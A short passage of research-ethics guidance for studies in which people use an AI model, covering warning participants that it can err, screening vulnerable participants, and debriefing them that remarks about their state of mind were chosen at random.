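Participants should be told in advance that the assistant can be wrong. This warning may make them more careful than ordinary users, but it can be brief and accurate. For example, Recchia and colleagues told people that their model was right most of the time but not always.

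Remarks about a participant's state of mind need extra care, because someone who is already anxious or unwell might take them seriously. Researchers should screen for such people before the study begins. Afterward, they should tell everyone who saw a remark that a computer chose it at random, regardless of what the participant wrote. Otherwise, a participant who was told she seemed tired might keep wondering why.
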